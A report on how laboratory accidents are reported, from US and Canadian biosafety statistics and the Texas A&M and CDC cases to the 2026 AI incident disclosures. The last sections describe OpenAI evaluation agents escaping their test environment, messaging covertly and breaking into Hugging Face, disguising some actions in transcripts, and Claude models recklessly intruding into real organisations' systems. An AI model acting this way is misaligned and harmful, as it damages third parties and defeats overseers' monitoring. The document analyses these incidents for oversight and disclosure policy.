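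Under the draft, institutions would report fewer minor accidents to NIH. NIH would still expect reports of every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and every release that could endanger the community. But institutions would not normally report a BSL-2 exposure to NIH if it needed only first aid. In return, they would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including those not sent to NIH.

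This would be the most open of the rules described here. A neighbour of a university laboratory could read about its accidents without filing a request or waiting for a national report. A researcher who wanted a national total would still have to collect reports from each institution's website, though NIH would make this easier by requiring a standard form.

### What laboratories report

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory later recovered the material in the ninth. In 42 of the releases, the programme agreed with the laboratory that there was little or no risk to staff. The other 231 exposed workers to a select agent. Laboratories gave 945 people medical follow-up, ranging from symptom checks to antibiotics, and none of them fell ill.

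Unregistered laboratories, which do not specialise in dangerous pathogens, accounted for 190 of the releases and 876 of the 945 people who needed follow-up. The programme lists as a typical cause the handling of a patient's sample on an open bench, without suitable protective equipment, before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. If the law had covered only registered laboratories, the figures would have left out more than nine in ten of these people.

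The number of reports a year has risen more than tenfold since the programme's early years. HHS and USDA, the US departments of health and agriculture, received 83 reports of thefts, losses and releases from February 2003 to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. They received 282 in 2024. Registered laboratories alone reported 83 releases that year, as many as all the thefts, losses and releases reported from 2003 to 2006.

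The number of registered laboratories has mostly fallen since 2015, and hospital laboratories may have learned that they must report, so the increase doesn't mean that laboratories have become 13 times as dangerous. The government also changed the list of select agents in January 2025, which could raise or lower later figures.

Canada's figures cover a wider range of pathogens and give more detail about what went wrong. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) covers 185 reports from that year. They include 71 confirmed exposure incidents, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection, with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Two more incidents were suspected infections, one with the same bacterium and one with tuberculosis. Laboratories also submitted 67 reports of incidents without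 exposure.

Ordinary mistakes caused most of the exposures. Laboratories could report several types of problem for each incident. The most common was a faulty or ignored procedure (22 times), followed by injuries from needles, blades or broken glass (17), spills (16) and missing or inadequate protective equipment (16). When laboratories investigated further, they cited human factors, such as cutting corners or losing concentration, in 44 of the 71 incidents and equipment in 24.

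The written descriptions often mention staff who opened or examined culture plates on an open bench without knowing that the plates held a dangerous pathogen. Bedson's staff in Birmingham also worked on the open bench, although they knew they were handling smallpox. About three-quarters of the people affected were technicians, and half of those technicians had at least eight and a half years of laboratory experience, so inexperience explains only some of the accidents.

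Tran and colleagues also measured the time from each incident to its report. The median was five days in 2024, down from 16 in 2016. The longest delay was 57 days in 2024, compared with 2,062 days, more than five and a half years, among the 2018 reports. The figures don't include the date of detection, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from late detection and how much from slow reporting.

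### How much would a rule limited to infections miss?

If the law required laboratories to report only when someone fell ill, they would have much less paperwork, but the Canadian and American systems would lose nearly everything they now record.

| System and period | Exposure incidents | Confirmed infections | Suspected infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents, 2024 | 231 | 0 | – |
| Canada, 2024 | 71 | 1 | 2 |
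| Canada, 2016–2024 | 507 | 14 | 19 |

From 2016 to 2024, 14 of Canada's 507 confirmed exposure incidents were confirmed infections. A law that required laboratories to report only confirmed infections would have missed the other 493, or 97%. If it had also covered suspected infections, it would have missed 474. In the United States, a law limited to confirmed infections would have produced no reports about select agents in 2024 and one in 2023, when the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases but only one exposure led to illness.

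Canada had only one confirmed infection in 2024, too few to show much about how accidents usually happen, but its 71 exposures are enough to show that open benches and missing face protection are recurring problems. An authority that received reports only of infections would probably not notice a laboratory with ten needle injuries until another one made someone ill.

A rule that requires laboratories to report only infections could also lead to more infections. Exposed workers in the United States received follow-up that sometimes included preventive antibiotics, which may be one reason none fell ill in 2024. These antibiotics work best soon after an exposure, before symptoms appear. A laboratory can offer them without telling the government, but a duty to report exposures gives staff a reason to mention an exposure at once.

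The 3% figure measures how much a narrower law would have left out of this set of reports, not the true risk of infection from an exposure. Staff probably report an illness more readily than a small splash, and if so, the real share of exposures that cause infection is lower. But it could also be higher, because an infection without symptoms may go unnoticed, and a worker who catches a common bacterium may never connect it with the laboratory. The risk also varies greatly between pathogens and types of accident.

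Even a broad reporting law depends on people choosing to report. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may be under-reporting and that nobody can estimate by how much. Canada's rate of reported incidents rose from 38 per 1,000 licences in 2022 to 67.5 in 2024, and they think better awareness of the rules may explain part of the increase.

The differences between types of laboratory are just as hard to interpret. Private companies held half of Canada's licences in 2024 but reported only six of the 71 exposure incidents, or 11.5 per 1,000 licences. Universities reported 109 per 1,000, hospitals 157 and government public health laboratories 262. Companies may do less hazardous work under each licence, or do it more carefully. They may also leave small incidents unreported, which would explain why the incidents they did report affected four people on average, about twice the overall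 figure. Six incidents are too few to decide between these explanations.

### What the published record contains

Most countries have no national count, so researchers have tried to build one from published accounts. Two of the best-known figures come from the same study, a review by Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe* that found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections between 2000 and 2021. The Chatham House mapping that Ross and Harper (2023) described for policymakers in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* is an account of that review, so its 309 infections are not independent confirmation.

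The researchers searched scientific literature and official reports worldwide for accidents involving people or animals. The 309 infections came from 94 reports and involved 51 pathogens. Nearly 70% of the known causes were procedural errors, such as choosing the wrong protective equipment or mishandling a specimen. The next most common entry, at 9.1%, was "unknown". The researchers often could not tell whether the laboratory had failed to find the cause or had found it but not recorded it.

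About half of the infected people had caught a single type of *Salmonella*. Many of these cases came from clusters that American health officials traced to teaching laboratories. Officials found the clusters because many people fell ill with the same strain at about the same time. A single technician's infection would have been much harder to trace to a laboratory, and few journals would have published the case.

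Ross and Harper call the published cases a "tiny fraction" of the infections that occur. They also warn against reading the published total as a sign of progress since an earlier count of nearly 4,000 infections worldwide up to 1976. The researchers who made that count had surveyed laboratory staff as well as reading the literature, so they heard about unpublished accidents.

One of those older surveys provides the most direct measurement of the gap. In 1951 Sulkin and Pike reported on a questionnaire they had sent to about 5,000 American laboratories. They counted 1,342 infections, only about a third of which had appeared in the literature. The count omits any infections that staff had forgotten or preferred not to mention, so the published share was probably even lower. Medicine and publishing have changed so much since then that the ratio can't simply be applied today.

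*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2021) lists 71 events over 42 years, drawn from academic papers, policy documents and sources that were hard to obtain. Manheim and Lewis were interested in accidents that might lead to a global catastrophe, so they collected events involving highly infectious pathogens and included exposures, both accidental and deliberate, as well as infections.

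Canadian laboratories confirmed 71 exposure incidents in 2024 alone, coincidentally the same number as on Manheim and Lewis's list. Most of them would not have qualified for that list, because they involved milder pathogens. But 27 of the 75 pathogens identified in them belonged to risk group 3, which includes the agents of tuberculosis and plague. Even allowing for the different definitions, one country with a reporting law records about as many exposures to serious pathogens in a few years as Manheim and Lewis could find worldwide over four decades.

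Such lists still prove that particular kinds of accident can happen, and they preserve details that national statistics leave out. But they over-represent deaths, outbreaks and unusual pathogens, because an event is listed only if somebody outside the laboratory learns of it and it seems worth writing about.

### Canada's count against the published record

Canada's mandatory reports allow a rough check on how much the literature misses, because they overlap with the review by Blacksell and colleagues from 2016 to 2021. Canadian laboratories had ten confirmed infections in that period, according to yearly figures from Tran and colleagues. An earlier Canadian analysis by El Jaouhari and colleagues counted nine incidents. The counts probably differ because laboratories later updated their reports.

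The review found 309 infections worldwide in 22 years, or about 14 a year. At that rate, there would be about 84 in six years. If the published record were complete, Canada's ten infections would be 12% of the world total. A share that large is very unlikely, because Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people and produces about 2% of its economic output.

The same figures give an estimate of what the literature would show for Canada. Assume that Canada does 2% of the world's laboratory work and that published infections are spread in proportion:

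Expected published infections = 14 a year × 6 years × 0.02 ≈ 1.7

The mandatory system recorded ten. On these assumptions, published accounts would include about one in six of the infections that Canadian laboratories reported to their government.

The weakest assumption is Canada's share of laboratory work. If it were 5%, the literature would contain about four Canadian infections, and the gap would shrink to a factor of two or three. Wealthy countries also publish more about their accidents than poor ones, which would narrow the gap further. With numbers this small, equally safe laboratories could by chance easily have had five infections in six years, or eighteen. Even five would be about three times the estimate of 1.7.

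The review also searched official reports, so some of its 309 infections may come from Canada's annual surveillance. If so, journals and news coverage contain fewer cases than the calculation assumes, and the gap between them and the count from mandatory reporting is larger.

The comparison suggests that published accounts greatly understate how often laboratory workers become infected. Multiplying 309 by six would not give a reliable world total, because other countries have different laboratories, pathogens and publication habits, and Canada's own count depends on people who report voluntarily or because they fear the consequences of staying silent. The comparison also can't show whether Canadian laboratories are safer than others, because no comparable national count exists.

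An accident can go unpublished without anyone having hidden it. The laboratories notified the Canadian government of all ten infections, and most probably went unpublished because journals have little interest in routine infections. In a country without a reporting law, outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished infection was equally routine or whether the laboratory deliberately concealed it.

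## Why do laboratories stay silent, and what makes them report?

A reporting law gives officials something to enforce, but a laboratory can still keep quiet. In April 2006 Texas A&M University learned that one of its researchers had caught brucellosis at work. Federal rules required the university to tell the Select Agent Program immediately, but it did so only a year later, after a campaign group found out. In 2014 US federal agencies announced their own accidents with anthrax, influenza and smallpox, but staff at one laboratory had known about a contaminated sample for nearly seven weeks before their agency's leaders did.

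### A year of silence at Texas A&M

The accident happened on 9 February 2006, in an experiment that turned *Brucella* into a fine mist. GAO told Congress in October 2007 that a researcher who normally worked on tuberculosis had come to help run the mist chamber. She was neither trained nor authorised to work with *Brucella*. Investigators concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes, probably while she was cleaning the chamber in loose-fitting safety glasses.

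She noticed nothing at the time. She fell ill more than six weeks later, and her doctor thought she had influenza. When a specialist found an unknown microbe in her blood, she remembered the experiment. The state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April, and she told the university.

Up to that point the delay came from late detection. The university then knew what had happened and where, but passed up at least one clear chance to disclose it. In November 2006 GAO's investigators, who were studying the growth of high-containment laboratories, met all the key officials who knew about the infection. The investigators asked whether any worker had come into contact with a select agent, and nobody mentioned the infection. On a later visit the university gave them an investigation report that was dated June 2006 but discussed events of 2007. The university never explained the date.

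Government inspectors had missed the accident too. A CDC team visited 13 days after it happened and recorded 47 departures from the rules, but even the researcher did not yet know she had been infected.

The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, discovered the infection by chance in unrelated papers it had obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. The university notified CDC in April 2007. CDC's inspectors then found medical records showing that several workers had antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those cases either. The Sunshine Project accused the university of withholding them despite records requests going back to October 2006, in a press release that Fierce Biotech carried as *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*.

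University officials said they had believed they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). That may explain their silence about the antibody results, but not about the *Brucella* case, which was a confirmed illness. The university's chancellor blamed incompetence, not conspiracy. Some evidence supports him, since the biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist who told GAO that he had no training in biosafety. Incompetence explains the November meeting less well, because officials there only had to answer a question.

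In April 2007 CDC stopped Texas A&M's work on *Brucella*, and on 30 June it extended the order to every select agent on the campus. CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reported a spokesman's statement that the agency had never issued such a broad suspension. Eighteen investigators arrived in July and found that CDC had not approved some experiments, that three vials were missing, and that people without clearance had access to select agents in at least seven cases. Two senior research officials resigned.

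In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine for select agent violations. Its new president, Elsa Murano, had proposed the sum so that research could restart sooner, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The law allowed up to $500,000 for each violation. The health department's inspector general counted more than a dozen violations, enough for a fine of over $6 million, but the university disputed the count.

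### The federal accidents of 2014

CDC's anthrax accident began on 5 June 2014, when a scientist in its bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax with a chemical treatment that had worked on *Brucella*. But anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. The scientist checked the samples after 24 hours, saw no growth, and over the following week took the material to laboratories with fewer precautions. On 13 June a colleague found anthrax growing on one of the test plates.

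The laboratory reported the accident immediately, both inside CDC and to the Select Agent Program. Congress and the public heard six days later, on 19 June. The next day the director, Thomas Frieden, apologised to CDC's staff for the delay, according to a House Committee on Energy and Commerce staff memo, *Hearing on "Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident"* (2014). CDC (2014), a review published on 11 July, acknowledged that scientists near the affected rooms had first learned of the accident when they saw colleagues closing and decontaminating those rooms. As many as 84 staff might have breathed in spores, though none fell ill.

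The review also disclosed four similar accidents at CDC over the previous decade, one of them in the same laboratory. But prompt reports are not always accurate. US Department of Agriculture inspectors found that CDC's reports to the Select Agent Program omitted the locations of some vials and initially gave the wrong number of specimens that might contain live anthrax.

The influenza accident took much longer to come out. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) reconstructs it from interviews and door records. On 17 January a scientist hurrying to a noon meeting contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a strain that can kill people. The work should have taken at least an hour and a half, but the scientist left the laboratory 51 minutes after last opening the freezer. In March CDC sent some of the contaminated virus to an Agriculture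 Department poultry laboratory, where chickens died unexpectedly.

The poultry laboratory told CDC about the contamination on 23 May. The head of the CDC team confirmed it that day but did not tell a supervisor. The branch chief found out only when another CDC team, still working with the same contaminated stock, complained of odd results on 23 June. The report reached CDC's leaders and the Select Agent Program on 9 July. CDC made it public two days later, along with the anthrax review.

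| | Texas A&M, *Brucella* | CDC, anthrax | CDC, influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 9 February 2006 | 6–12 June 2014 | 17 January 2014 |
| Detected | 16 April 2006 | 13 June | 23 May |
| Traced | 16 April 2006 | 13 June | Late May |
| Notified | April 2007 | 13 June | 9 July |
| Made public | April 2007, by the Sunshine Project | 19 June | 11 July |

On 11 July, Frieden also gave news of six vials labelled "variola", the smallpox virus, which had been found in an abandoned store in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the NIH campus. Tests were unfinished but had already shown that some of the virus was alive, according to CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*. A reporting rule could not have revealed vials that everyone had forgotten, but a thorough inventory might have.

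The accidents delayed CDC's work and damaged its reputation. It closed the anthrax and influenza laboratories, reassigned the head of the anthrax laboratory, and stopped all its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories from sending out biological material. Frieden told a congressional hearing on 16 July that the agency had treated earlier lapses as unrelated and had "missed a crucial pattern" (Associated Press, 2014).

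### Why staff do not report

In a 2009 report, GAO listed eight barriers to reporting, including poor training, fear of punishment, embarrassment and having to go through several layers of management to reach the biosafety office. The list came from published literature, not from a survey of laboratory staff, so it does not show which barriers are common. The CDC reviews of 2014 are more direct evidence because the reviewers interviewed each person involved. However, the reviews cover only two accidents, and those interviewed could expect disciplinary action.

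Laboratories often don't report an accident because nobody has noticed it. The CDC scientist who handled the anthrax meant to destroy the test plates after 24 hours but could not open the steriliser door, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the accident if the door had worked.

Staff may also notice an event and not think it matters. The head of the influenza team told interviewers that their first concern was for a colleague at the poultry laboratory, who had wasted time and money because of CDC's mistake. When the team leader did think of the reporting rules, they decided the rules did not apply, because both laboratories had handled the virus behind the right barriers and so nothing had got out. The branch chief did not think of the rules at first either.

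The documents support this explanation, though it may sound self-serving. Neither the official guidance nor the team leader's training covered this kind of unauthorised transfer. CDC judged that the delay was not deliberate. It still criticised the team leader, reasonably, because another team went on using the contaminated virus for a month.

Fear of blame is harder to document, since people who keep quiet for that reason rarely say so. GAO told Congress in 2007 that people in the field generally believe a laboratory infection is the worker's own fault, which gives both the worker and the laboratory a reason to avoid attention. In 2014, Frieden called for disciplining anyone who had failed to report an accident or had knowingly broken protocol, according to Medical Xpress (2014). This could have encouraged some scientists to report and discouraged others. A scientist who had caused an accident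 by knowingly breaking protocol would face discipline even after reporting it, but might escape discipline by saying nothing.

The greater fear for managers may be closure. GAO's 2007 testimony mentioned that a funder might look more closely at a laboratory that reported an accident, then suspend its research or cut its later funding. Nobody at Texas A&M is known to have given this as a reason for not reporting. But the university's laboratories closed once CDC began to investigate, and managers elsewhere could see that.

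CDC's anthrax review found that some staff had "serious reservations" about telling the whole agency before they had established the facts, which is a more respectable motive for silence. The reviewers concluded that CDC should still have told people earlier, even with incomplete information. Colleagues who may have inhaled anthrax need to start antibiotics before the investigation is complete.

These reasons can apply to staff or to the institution. At Texas A&M, the infected researcher told the university about her infection, and the university kept it from the government. At CDC's influenza laboratory, a scientist kept an accident from managers, who made it public soon after they learned of it. A promise not to punish staff would have done little at Texas A&M, because the researcher had already told her employer.

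### The cost of reporting and the cost of getting caught

Suppose that an institution cares only about cost. It will report an accident if

R < p × F

where R is what reporting will cost it, p is the chance that someone will find out if it stays silent, and F is what it will pay if that happens. With Texas A&M's fine of $1 million as F and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the right-hand side is $100,000. The university would report if it expected an honest report to cost less than that, and otherwise keep quiet.

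Discovery cost the university more than the fine. Murano said the biodefence laboratory accounted for 1% of the university's $570 million annual research spending, or $5.7 million. The suspension held up about $3.7 million of that work between CDC's order of 30 June 2007 and the settlement nearly eight months later. Adding the fine brings the total to about $4.7 million. The table shows how likely discovery must be for reporting to cost less than silence. It uses three assumed scenarios for the cost of reporting: minor paperwork and an inspection, a closure a tenth as long as the real one, and a closure just as long.

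| Cost of an honest report | If discovery brings only the $1 million fine | If discovery brings the fine and the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | More than 5% | More than 1% |
| $370,000 | More than 37% | More than 8% |
| $3.7 million | Reporting never pays | More than 79% |

The last row may be closest to what officials faced in 2006. An honest report would probably have led CDC to find the same unapproved experiments and missing vials and impose a similar suspension. The university would then have saved money by staying silent unless the chance of discovery was above 79%. Even a fine of $6 million would have lowered that threshold only to about 38%.

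The officials had little reason to think discovery that likely. Neither a federal inspection nor a direct question from GAO had turned up anything. The usual penalty was also much smaller than $1 million. By April 2009, CDC had referred 48 registered institutions to the health department's inspector general for possible violations, and 13 of them had paid a total of $1,997,000, including Texas A&M's $1 million. The other 12 had paid an average of about $83,000. Some cases may still have been open, and the figures also cover violations other than concealment.

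This model simplifies a good deal. The $3.7 million overstates the harm, because delaying a dollar of research is less harmful than losing it. The figures also omit bad publicity, which Edward Hammond, the director of the Sunshine Project, thought harmed the university most. The consequences also differ for officials and their institution. The university paid the fine from its research compliance budget, while two of its officials resigned.

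But the inequality helps explain why CDC was quicker to go public. Dozens of employees were taking antibiotics, so CDC could hardly have kept the anthrax accident secret, and p was close to 1. An outside laboratory already knew about the influenza virus, and a House committee had started to look into the anthrax accident. CDC may also have published because it thought it should, and its conduct is consistent with either motive.

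### Lighter penalties for those who come forward

A government can encourage laboratories to report incidents by punishing concealment more severely, searching harder for unreported incidents, or reducing the penalty for laboratories that report. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, worked out the third approach in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994).

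They began with a law that the authorities can enforce only some of the time. A violator who stays silent pays a fine F with probability p, or p × F on average. The government then charges a smaller but certain fine, set at or just below p × F, to anyone who reports their own violation. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, that would be just under $100,000. Violators then do slightly better by reporting.

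In the model, offering lighter fines to violators who report themselves doesn't encourage people to break the rules. A laboratory deciding whether to skip a safety step expected to lose $100,000 before the offer, and it expects to lose almost exactly as much afterwards. The government saves the money it would have spent investigating those who come forward, and violators who dislike risk can pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one. Reporting an accident with a pathogen also lets doctors treat exposed workers sooner, a benefit outside the basic model.

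The less likely an incident is to be discovered, the larger the discount for reporting it has to be. If a hidden incident would draw a $1 million fine but has only a 2% chance of being discovered, the fine for reporting it can't exceed $20,000, or silence will be cheaper on average. If nobody ever inspects, even a token fine will keep laboratories quiet, so lenience works only if there is also enforcement.

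The fine is also the only part of R that a government fully controls. It can waive the fine, but it can't stop newspapers from writing about the accident, and it shouldn't promise to leave an unsafe laboratory open. The suspension probably hurt Texas A&M more than the fine did. A safe harbour, a legal promise to spare those who report promptly some or all penalties, may therefore be too weak to persuade the laboratories with the most to hide. The idea has nonetheless spread well beyond laboratories, and some proposals would extend it to AI developers.

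The model also assumes that violators know what they have done. Laboratories often discover an infection or a leak only if they look for it, and a duty to report whatever they find gives them a reason not to look.

Texas A&M had Q fever results to conceal only because it regularly tested its *Coxiella* workers for antibodies. About half of people who catch Q fever never feel ill, so without the tests some infections would have gone undetected. After the scandal, the university at first reported every raised antibody result to CDC. Then it argued that some workers might have caught the infection elsewhere, one in a laboratory in China. It told CDC that an exposure should count only once symptoms appeared, and it stopped reporting raised antibodies in workers without symptoms.

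CDC disagreed, and in January 2008 it published guidance that covered such results. GAO thought the guidance too weak and wanted laboratories to treat a raised result as evidence of exposure until someone proved otherwise. But a stricter rule gives a laboratory a stronger reason not to test at all. CDC had found that Texas A&M's *Brucella* workers did not get the right blood tests, although nothing suggests that the university was trying to avoid raised results.

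Lower fines for reporting do not solve the problem, because a laboratory that never tests still pays nothing. It would be better to make the tests compulsory and punish laboratories that skip them. An inspector can see from the records that a test is missing, whereas the CDC team that visited 13 days after the *Brucella* accident could not see the infection.

### Confidential reports or public ones?

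After the Texas A&M case, both critics and defenders of the university wanted laboratories to report more, but they disagreed about who should be able to read the reports. At the House hearing in October 2007, the university's interim president, Ed Davis, and Representative Michael Burgess called for a no-fault system in which staff and managers could report accidents without penalty, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs* (2007). Burgess said such reporting had worked in aviation.

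American pilots can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and a separate board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. GAO was initially attracted to this model for laboratories, but by 2009 it had doubts. Pilots usually know when they have flown at the wrong height, but laboratory workers may not know that an exposure has happened, or whether it is serious enough to report.

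The laboratory cases provide some support for keeping efforts to learn from accidents separate from punishment. After the Birmingham prosecution and the Beijing dismissals, managers elsewhere could not be sure that speaking openly would protect them from punishment. Small laboratories also find it hard to publish an account of an accident without identifying the person involved, who may be ill.

Ronald Atlas, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, questioned the point of publicizing accidents that posed no danger to the public. He told Inside Higher Ed that laboratories should report first to local or state health authorities, who could judge the risk and involve the federal government if necessary.

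Hammond thought secrecy was the problem. He told the House hearing that his group's revelations about Texas A&M had led other laboratories to send CDC many more reports. He was an interested witness, and the published account of his testimony gives no figures. But his claim fits the University of Texas at Austin's admission that year that, over seven years, it had failed to report 10 of the 13 accidents it should have reported to the federal government. Publicity about one university apparently made others think that discovery was more likely, as the inequality would predict.

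The Texas A&M case is awkward for supporters of confidentiality. The Select Agent Program already kept individual notifications confidential, so the university could have told CDC about the infection without making it public, but it still said nothing. The infection became known because a state law let outsiders read the university's records. A confidentiality rule broad enough to cover those records would have lowered p almost to zero.

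Confidentiality can protect a technician from an angry supervisor, but it can also protect an institution from the people it has put at risk. The CDC staff who watched colleagues decontaminating the rooms next door had the strongest claim to know about the anthrax, yet they had to guess. If an institution may decide for itself that an accident was harmless and keep the report private, the people at risk cannot question its judgement, ask for treatment or seek compensation.

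In *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide*, Gillum, Vogel and Moritz write that, as biosafety professionals, they understand why institutions keep accidents private. Institutions worry about their reputation, workers' medical records, sensational news stories and attacks by people who oppose their research. The paper proposes that laboratories report to a neutral third party. This would help a worker who doesn't trust the managers, but it would help exposed people only if the third party had a duty to tell them.

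A laboratory can protect the person who reports an accident without hiding the accident. It can withhold the name of the person who made the mistake and still tell everyone who may have been exposed, on the same day. It can then publish what went wrong once the facts are clearer. Immunity can cover staff who report honest mistakes but not managers who fail to pass the reports on. This would have protected the influenza scientist at CDC, but not the officials who kept quiet in front of GAO.

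No study has compared laboratories that report confidentially with similar ones that must publish. NIH's 2026 proposal could provide a test, because it would require universities to post all their incident reports online, including those for minor accidents. If staff respond by leaving minor accidents out, reported needle injuries and spills should fall while the number of infections stays the same.

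## How have AI developers disclosed incidents that began in their own testing?

In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed a series of incidents in which their models acted against outside organisations during tests. The companies often took months to find an incident, but usually announced it within two weeks of finding it. In the best-known case, the victim announced a break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

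### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation measured how well the models could attack computers, so OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. OpenAI published the fullest account of its response in a technical report on 26 August.

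On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in the company's research network. They linked it to an evaluation in which agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, were leaving one another messages in a shared store of software. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

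Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline and told the software's maker about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the agents had set up a message board, or why it mattered.

In late May, another team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. At about the same time, agents in an unrelated project wrote files to Hugging Face's site, using login details that other people had left exposed. OpenAI has found no link between those files and the July break-in. It disclosed these earlier events in August.

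The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

On 19 July the monitoring tool raised another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They had no reason yet to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

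OpenAI told the victim within about a day of the second alert and told the public a day later. The more serious delay was the 22 days between the two alerts, when the break-in took place. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

A short pause in June might not have been enough, though. The company interrupted its tests in early July to repair the store, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to exchange messages. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to work out what the agents were doing.

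OpenAI's quick announcement is weak evidence of how it would act if a victim hadn't noticed a break-in. This break-in was already public, and Hugging Face would probably have identified the source soon, because its files contained the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI has since begun rewriting its response plan. The new version will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate and specify who decides whether to stop a test, isolate a system or notify affected parties.

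### The outside review

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the incident. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

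The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not notice the operation until 19 July. The reviewers also evaluated transcripts, which record a model's actions and written reasoning, and found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of them. All the disguises were small in scale, but transcripts are the main evidence of what happened in a test, so even occasional tampering makes an investigation harder.

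The review did not assess how OpenAI had disclosed the incident or responded to it. OpenAI set the review's date range, 26 June to 13 July, and the review addressed seven agreed questions, none of which covered the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. Nearly all the transcripts the team read were from 7 July or later. The team also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI is therefore still the only source for its account of the June alert and of who knew about it.

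OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. According to METR, the text mentions any removal that was important to the conclusions. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited the published version to 30 direct extracts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

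METR needs developers' goodwill to do this kind of work. Its reviewers acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that the worry had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The worry is sensible, but it is also a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the investigators and their questions.

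The first visit was meant to last only two days, but OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back to address gaps and questions they had raised. It also gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts. These steps make it less likely that OpenAI was trying to hide what the agents had done. However, the reviewers had no mandate to examine what OpenAI's staff had done.

### What Anthropic found when it searched

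Anthropic began to review its old test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter to the company from the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

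All three incidents happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic said that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions and that it was still trying to reach one of them (Fortune, 2026).

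These disclosures are better evidence of a willingness to report than OpenAI's was, because no victim had noticed anything and Anthropic might have kept the incidents secret for a long time. But OpenAI's announcement was bound to make people ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them, and a company that had said nothing in July would have looked much worse if its own incidents had come out later.

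The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, before the investigators had started work. Anthropic announced the incident on 9 September. By then the company had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and had found no other case of similar or greater severity.

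In September Anthropic also corrected its July announcement. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and had said that Claude appeared to think its targets were part of a simulation. It based this on what the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran parts of the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. They found that making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless.

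Anthropic attributed the earlier mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Waiting would have been worse, and CDC's reviewers concluded the same about the 2014 anthrax accident. The affected organisations needed to know at once that someone had got into their systems, but an explanation of the model's reasoning could wait until September. The July announcement would have needed less correction if it had stated the facts and left the explanation open.

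Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the incidents also led Anthropic to pause outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and to suspend some of its riskier training on such models for several weeks. Some of that training was still on hold at the beginning of September.

### Incidents that outsiders found

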